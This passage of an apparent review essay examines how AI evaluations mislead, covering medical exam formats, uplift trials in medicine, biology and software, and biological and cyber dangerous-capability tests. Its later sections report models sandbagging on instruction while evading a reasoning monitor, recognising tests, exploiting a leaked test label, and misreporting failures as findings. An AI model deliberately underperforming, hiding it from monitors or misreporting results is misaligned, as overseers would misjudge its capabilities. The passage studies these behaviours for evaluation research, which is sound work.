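The drops therefore show that a MedQA score depends on question format, but not that a model lacks the medical knowledge. A model could contain the knowledge that a patient needs only reassurance and still pick the least bad treatment when reassurance isn't on the list. Asking for a written answer with no options would help to distinguish missing knowledge from sensitivity to format. Questions in which "None of the other answers" appears but is wrong would also help, because a model that had only become more likely to choose that option would fail them.

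Even so, the result matters for medical use because patients don't come with a list of five options that is certain to include the correct one. A model that assists a doctor has to detect when none of the obvious explanations fits.

### Tests of newer models

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may not show drops of the same size. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models had smaller drops than the other four, and Gu and colleagues found that newer generations did better under the altered conditions in their study. Both results suggest that the weakness shrinks as models improve.

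A study from April 2026 by Rao and colleagues examined newer models with a different method from the altered-question tests. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 standard cases, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The results expose a related gap, because an exam that asks only for the final diagnosis doesn't measure whether a model would have considered the right possibilities before the test results came back.

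In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) describe MedEvalArena, a benchmark whose questions evaluators can regenerate, and test six frontier models on it. Fresh questions guard against contamination, but evaluators would still have to vary the question format to measure how much the score depends on it.

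## From test scores to what people can do with a model

A model that answers medical questions correctly in any format may still do little for the people who consult it. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or receive good advice and ignore it. A beginner in a laboratory may accept the advice but lack the skill to carry it out. Suppose a model is right in 95 per cent of cases when it has all the facts. If people supply those facts 70 per cent of the time and act on a right answer half the time, the model leads them to the right outcome in

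0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.33,

or a third of cases. A perfect model would raise this by less than two percentage points, whereas getting people to act on every right answer would double it.

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give some people access to the model, leave others with their usual tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do. The comparison group is essential because people can often do the task without AI. If 40 per cent of people choose the right treatment with a model and 40 per cent choose it with a search engine, the uplift is zero, however well the model does on its own.

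Evidence about a model's usefulness comes in four stages, each closer to real use than the one before:

1. Written questions supply the relevant facts and ask for an answer.
2. Simulated cases require the model to collect the facts, usually by questioning a program that holds them.
3. User trials have people work with the model on set cases or tasks.
4. Studies in practice follow real patients or real work.

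### Simulated cases and old records

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, proposing diagnoses and choosing tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on simulated consultations based on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask questions or order tests. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

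A newer version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the difficult cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

Those physicians could consult textbooks and the internet. In the Korean-language article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 박 (2026) reports that physicians without references scored only 22 per cent on the difficult cases. The system was therefore 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up and 3.8 times as accurate as those who could not. In the Ukrainian-language article *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) points out that specialists took no part,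 although they usually handle cases this hard. Сизов adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's panel arrangement contributed a further gain.

The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO can gather facts, which an exam doesn't test, as well as interpret them. But a program that holds a case file is easier to question than a frightened patient, and medical journals tend to choose puzzling cases with a definite answer. Results on such cases can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes either. Microsoft has arranged a study of real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

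Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested OpenAI's o1-preview on real emergency records from 76 patients (M3 Global Research), in a study that Science published in April 2026. They graded the model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Its diagnosis was correct or close to correct in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

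A gap of 12 points among 76 patients is about nine people. Hospital staff had already treated all 76, so the charts contained what the staff had thought to ask and record. Nobody had to decide whether to act on the model's answer.

### Members of the public seeking advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a very severe headache during a night out. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search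 or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The figures are percentages of cases.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a user | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

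The people using these models did much worse than the models alone. In all three groups, fewer than 34.5 per cent of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 per cent chose the right action. The control group was about as good at choosing an action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

The table helps show where the losses occurred. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the person began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later.

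An even larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models mentioned one in 69 per cent of cases, but people listed one in less than 35 per cent. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The scoring may account for part of the gap between models working alone and people using them. An answer earned credit if it included at least one relevant condition, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more when working alone had a better chance of including a relevant one.

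The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests from the earlier stages would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually exceeded the 60 per cent pass mark. But the models' exam scores had almost no relation to how well people did when using them. When a language model played the patient instead, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients were also too uniform, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

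The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe symptoms more fully, or might panic. Doctors can also have difficulty using AI advice. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases.

### A favourable result from working clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and raises an alert when it detects a likely mistake, so the clinician doesn't have to decide when to consult it or what to ask.

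In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had AI Consult with colleagues who didn't. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits. By their count, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

The tool avoids some of the problems in the Oxford trial because it takes its facts from the medical record and gives its advice to someone trained to judge it. But clinicians at first left many serious alerts unresolved, and Penda had to encourage and coach them to respond. The benefit came from the software and the coaching together, so a clinic that only installed the software might gain less.

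The reviewers worked from written notes, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, their care could have looked better than it was. The study found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later reported that they did not feel better, but most primary-care patients recover anyway. If 4 per cent of patients remained unwell without the tool and 3.6 per cent with it, a study would need about 36,000 visits in each group, nearly twice as many as this one had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the tool reduced errors, but very little evidence either way about its effect on health. A repeat without OpenAI's involvement would strengthen the evidence.

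### Novices in biology

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help people with little biological training, which matters for both scientific education and misuse. Both used frontier models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Both compared people who had the models with people who had only the internet, but their results were very different.

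| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Outcome | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | Completion of three core tasks |
| Without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Estimated effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The abstract of the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5 per cent without models gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 per cent. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate with models, which is still a large effect.

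On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had the internet but no AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, compared with 22.2 per cent for experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favours the novices if the novices had more time.

The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, the best model alone scored 60.5 per cent, while novices with models scored 42.2. Novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8 per cent while the best model alone scored 21.1. But a few participants had found some of its questions online, which may have helped them.

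The design has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did most of the written tasks, switching between working with and without models in a fixed order. Another 47, with science and programming experience, typically did one task each, either with or without models. On one of the eight sets, people without models scored slightly higher than people with them, 58.2 against 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave all the participants the key research paper, so nobody had to search for it.

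*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, in which 77 people were randomly assigned to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that represent parts of working with viruses. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without those filters.

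Four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the interval around the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The observed rate without models was 6.6 per cent. Doubling the odds from there would raise success to about 12 per cent, or from five people to nine or ten, and a trial of this size had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

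Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, about six days earlier than those without, of whom 55.3 per cent succeeded. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a pooled analysis, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

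Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies. If accuracy without models is 5 per cent, the computer-based study's interval means novices were 2.4 to 5.3 times as accurate with models, a range that hardly overlaps with the pooled laboratory estimate. A more likely reason is that someone at a computer can pass on a model's answer, but someone in a laboratory also has to carry it out by hand. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because people learn some manual skills best by watching. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and a novice may not have known enough to notice.

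Success on a sequence of tasks also depends on the tasks where a model doesn't help. Suppose models raise success on one of three tasks from 55.3 to 68.8 per cent and don't change it on the other two. If success on each task is independent, the share of people who complete all three rises only from 6.6 to 8.2 per cent, or about one extra person out of 77.

People may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image. But heavier users and people who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

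### Experienced software developers

People can also misjudge how much a model has helped them, as METR found in a 2025 trial of 16 experienced developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

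The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, so a survey would have wrongly reported a speedup. The slowdown may not apply to other developers or newer tools, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and had less to gain from a model's help than a newcomer would, and the tools dated from early 2025.

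METR ran a larger version of the trial from August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Returning developers from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR judged that the data probably understated the benefit.

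The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no benefit. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but said it could not give a reliable figure and began to redesign the experiment.

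### Work judged by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested how well models do its own work without an employee's help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning research and designing graphics. Epoch graded the models' work by the criteria it applies to its staff. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

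A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean the models could do 65 per cent of the work, since the criteria they missed may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other criteria the report met. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

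*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, in November, which covered six models. Again none met the standard for employees, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index would have been a poor guide to which model Epoch should use. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them grade themselves.

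The choice of tasks makes the models look less capable than they are. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators keep removing the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always show models failing. The test also doesn't measure uplift. A draft that meets 82 per cent of the criteria might save an employee hours, or it might take longer to correct than to write from scratch. To find out, Epoch would have to time its staff with and without the models.

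### Why trials describe older models

By the time researchers publish a trial, the models in it are usually out of date. The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and its paper appeared in February 2026. The laboratory trial of novices ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. Recruitment, ethical approval, weeks of participation and peer review take time, while developers release new models every few months.

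Newer models will probably do better in such trials, but nobody can calculate from their benchmark scores how much better. A model that asks about missing symptoms would address one cause of the poor results in Oxford, but one that only knows more medicine might not improve them, because people would still overlook its good suggestions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will help real users or just widen the gap between the model's performance and the users'. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable.

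Repeating a trial with the same tasks and a new model would measure the change directly, but it is getting harder to keep a comparison group from using AI. Search engines now include AI answers, which both biology studies had to block or avoid, and four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group still reported occasional use of AI. The developers in METR's research increasingly refused to work without it. Future trials may have to compare a new model with an older one, which would measure progress between models but not the total effect of having AI.

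An old trial is more useful if researchers recorded where people failed as well as how many succeeded. If a novice failed because the model gave a wrong answer, a better model might fix the problem within months. If the novice had the right instructions but lacked the manual skill to follow them, progress may depend more on practice, better demonstrations or laboratory automation.

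## Dangerous-capability evaluations and errors in both directions

The developers of scGPT and RETFound stood to gain from high scores, so people who retested such models mostly looked for reasons a score might be too high. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer may gain from a low score, because a high one can bring extra safeguards, delays and limits on use. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They argue that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities or to test for them too little. Companies may also have some incentive to report high scores, since an alarming score also suggests that their model is powerful.

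Errors in either direction do harm. An inflated score can raise a false alarm, and the resulting caution makes a model less useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Claude Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research because it passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. A score that is too low gives false reassurance, so people may use a dangerous model without adequate protection.

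### What the biological tests measure

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the widely used biological tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, developed it to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The questions draw on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

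Random guessing rarely gets a question right, because four true-or-false statements allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialisms. All-or-nothing marking helps explain the low score. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 0.8⁶ = 26 per cent of the time. At 91 per cent accuracy per statement, the score would be 57 per cent. A model can therefore more than double the experts' score by being only moderately more accurate on each statement.

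LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers a broader range of biological research, such as designing protocols, working with DNA sequences and interpreting figures. Most of this has little to do with weapons. FutureHouse created the ProtocolQA questions by inserting errors into published protocols, and Ho and Berg point out that a real person could look up the correct version. They are more critical of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions often resemble a science quiz.

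In Justen's 2025 comparison of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, the best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over about three years, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. The best models also beat the expert baselines on the biology questions in GPQA and on a LAB-Bench task about planning DNA cloning, all without tools. Three easier benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish good models from each other.

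Scores on the VCT have continued to rise. In June 2025, the highest score on the full test was 43.8 per cent, by o3. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 55.8 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others on the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of the test. Beam scored 52 per cent and the leader, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4, while experts scored 21.1.

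Gaps of a few points between these figures mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 per cent and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59, reversing their order although neither model had changed.

### Practical skill, and tests that every model passes

In mid-2025, question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Sceptics argue that written questions don't test the main obstacles to making a weapon. Ho and Berg discuss two of them, manual skills learned only through practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Novices in the 2026 laboratory trial gained much less from models than novices working at a computer did, which is some evidence that manual skills are an obstacle.

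Because of such doubts, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommended more precise accounts of how a model would increase the risk of physical harm, and realistic experiments with clear controls. It also advised governments not to require tests that lack theoretical validity or rigour.

The sceptics' argument also has limits. Ho and Berg found that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Some people also already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the possibility was hard to rule out. Much of the evidence was also impossible to check. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for concern seemed to be five times a baseline score of 25 per cent, which would be 125 per cent, and the published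 description did not include the range of possible scores.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends the tests on narrower grounds. If a model performs badly even when evaluators have drawn out its best work, it probably lacks knowledge that a dangerous assistant would need. Failing is therefore good evidence that a model is safe, but passing is weak evidence that it is dangerous, because a model that knows the theory may still be unable to guide anyone through the practical work. SecureBio also argues that benchmarks are cheaper than large uplift studies, which cost millions of dollars. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and much less to run on each new model. SecureBio has an interest in defending tests that it makes, but it lists their faults at length.

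Using the median expert's score as a threshold can rule out danger only for models that score below it. On a newer SecureBio test on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, a score of 31 per cent beats the median expert. Reflection AI found that all 13 models it tested scored higher than that, with the lowest at 48.3 per cent, so the threshold can no longer rule out danger for any of them.

People disagree about when a test is saturated. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated in 2025 because its models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought that was probably a mistake, because the best score was still far from perfect. A test can still measure progress between models while scores have room to rise. But once nearly every new model scores above the level that would cause concern, the test can't provide reassurance, even if the best score is far from perfect.

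Developers have had to judge dangerous capabilities under uncertainty. In *ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI reported that it was treating the product as highly capable in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

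The same problem affects tests of hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes a skilled person 12 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so the set could not be used to measure how long a task had to be before they started to fail. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

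### How much a test result should change a judgement

The value of a test depends on how often it misses danger and how often it raises a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous before the test, d the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and f the share of harmless models that it flags. Then

chance of danger after a positive result = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

chance of danger after a negative result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

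Suppose that 20 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 240 of the 800 harmless ones. A flagged model has a 180 / 420 = 43 per cent chance of being dangerous, so most alarms are false. The test clears 20 dangerous models and 560 harmless ones, so a cleared model has a 20 / 580 = 3 per cent chance of being dangerous.

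If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent, the test clears 100 dangerous models instead of 20. A model that tests negative then has a 100 / 660 = 15 per cent chance of being dangerous. A nearly saturated test errs in the other direction by flagging almost every model.

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if cleared |
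|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| Nearly saturated | 99% | 90% | 22% | 2% |

In the last row, a positive result raises the estimate only from 20 to 22 per cent. A negative result would still be reassuring, but only about 8 per cent of models would get one.

SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs far more than wrongly restricting a harmless one. If it costs 20 times as much, restricting a model makes sense whenever

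20 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which means whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 / 21, or about 5 per cent. With good elicitation, a cleared model falls below that line, at 3 per cent. With weak elicitation, the same negative result leaves the model well above it, at 15 per cent. The quality of the testing can thus change the right decision even when the reported result stays the same.

Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent negative results from the well-run test would reduce the chance of danger to about 0.5 per cent. But if the model refused to answer in both tests, or had too little computing time in both, the second result would add almost nothing to the first.

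All these rates are invented. To measure them, evaluators would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous or harmless, and no such set exists. The calculation still helps show which errors matter most.

### How a capable model can get a low score

The best measurements of underestimation come from varying computing time. Most tests of agents stop after the model has processed a fixed number of tokens, or pieces of text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising that limit on the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks. For the most capable models, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

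Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit stops models before they can finish the longest ones. Models solved about 8 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from the extra computation than older ones. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the higher limit. A tight budget can lead evaluators to underestimate both current capability and the rate of progress.

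More computation does not always help. Models gained about 25 per cent on two sets of software tasks when AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Tests of biological knowledge may therefore need less computation than tests of hacking, but evaluators would have to check this for each test.

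Refusals also lower scores. Developers train models to decline dangerous questions, and a model that refuses gets no credit, so its low score looks like ignorance. OpenAI therefore reports each biological score twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer. The company compares GPT-6 Astra's percentage scores with thresholds based on expert performance.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Expert threshold |
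|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA, with written answers | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

Whether Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, so the figures correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers that left out sensitive details, and 6 mistakes. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit on what the model knew. Leaving the refusals out gives 38 / 44 = 86 per cent, which is also above the threshold. But that figure may be too high or too low, because the model may have refused the hardest questions or the easiest ones.

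An alternative is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for several of its tests. Even this version sometimes refused or did poorly on dangerous biology tasks, and the company suspects that some of its weaknesses were more pronounced than in the released model. Removing the refusals doesn't guarantee a higher score. On one test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40.

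Some people also get more help from a model than others. Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's assistance from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts, an average would hide the most important point for safety, that at least some people could get expert-level help.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To see how large the effect could be, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. Whether such a drop would mislead anyone depends on how close the score is to the threshold. For example, a 16-point fall on the virology questions would still leave Astra above the expert threshold.

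Underperformance was much harder to detect in the newer model, Astra. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately missed, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch hidden sandbagging. The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but gives no evidence that it underperforms by choice.

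Anthropic looked for spontaneous sandbagging in 500 records of the helpful-only version's answers to biological tests and 300 records of Mythos 5.1's work on hacking tests. A model graded the records and found no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. If the grader could detect every case, finding none in 500 would put the rate below about 0.6 per cent. OpenAI's experiment gives reason to doubt that a grader could detect every case, at least when a model hides its intention well.

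A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Reflection AI counted how often models stated that they were being tested. Beam did so about as often in most of the company's safety tests as in ordinary conversations, but more often in tests that tried to trick it into misbehaving. The company acknowledges that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

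Anthropic found an example of this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. During a simulated conversation about emotional support, the tool's output described the exchange as an evaluation exercise, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned one. The model behaved well throughout, so in this case recognising the evaluation led to no harmful change in behaviour. Neither company's result shows how much such recognition might lower a capability score.

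### How a score can be too high

Tests for dangerous capabilities can also overstate what a model can do, for the same reasons as other benchmarks. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build an attack from the software flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different flaw that was already public. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated the score. To check, it built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two flaws that nobody had known about, so recall can't explain all of its ability.

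Contamination also means something different in a test for danger. A protein model that copies an answer from its training data has not shown that it can help with a new protein, but if a model recalls a published attack and makes it work, an attacker could use the result. Memorised knowledge is therefore part of the danger when a threat is already known. It is misleading mainly when evaluators want to know whether a model could create something new.

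Faulty setups can distort a score in either direction. OpenAI's test of protein binding gave the model five candidate molecules, only one of which bound its target. The model was not told how many were correct, but some early versions of Astra worked out the number from a label that the evaluators had accidentally left in the test environment. The final version of Astra scored 0 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent.

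Picking one candidate at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. A lack of biological knowledge alone therefore doesn't easily explain a score of zero, which probably also reflects how many candidates the model named. OpenAI, which has retired the test, set its threshold for concern at 30 per cent, only 10 percentage points above chance.

### Which lessons carry over

The most direct lesson from biology models is to compare a model's score with a simple method's score on the same unpublished data. Both companies now do this in a test developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The model must predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. On OpenAI's version, Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the measured results, compared with 0.288 for a simple baseline that used the protein model ESM2. OpenAI had set its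 threshold for concern at 0.600.

Astra had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from. A small model fitted to the same examples would be a stronger baseline than one that doesn't use them.

Anthropic's version of the task gave the model no labelled examples from the test's own set. Even without access to a protein model or any training data, Mythos 5.1, a general language model, outperformed a plain application of ESM2, a specialised biological model. A reader who expected frontier models to fail because scGPT had failed would have been wrong.

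Evaluators still need to check for other problems, such as broken graders, faults in the software around a model, and the difference between answering questions and helping people. But they now have to ask whether each fault could hide a capability as well as whether it could exaggerate one. Averages need particular care. On one of SecureBio's agent tasks, Reflection AI found that Beam's average score was 27.9 per cent, while the best of its three attempts averaged 51.6 per cent. A scientist who needs a dependable tool would care about the average score, while the best-of-three score would matter more to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a good result.

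In a small trial by Reflection, ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a laboratory plan for a hazardous task. Nobody carried out the plans. Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial was too small to support that and had no group without AI for comparison. Even if a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a group of ten would have no successes about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

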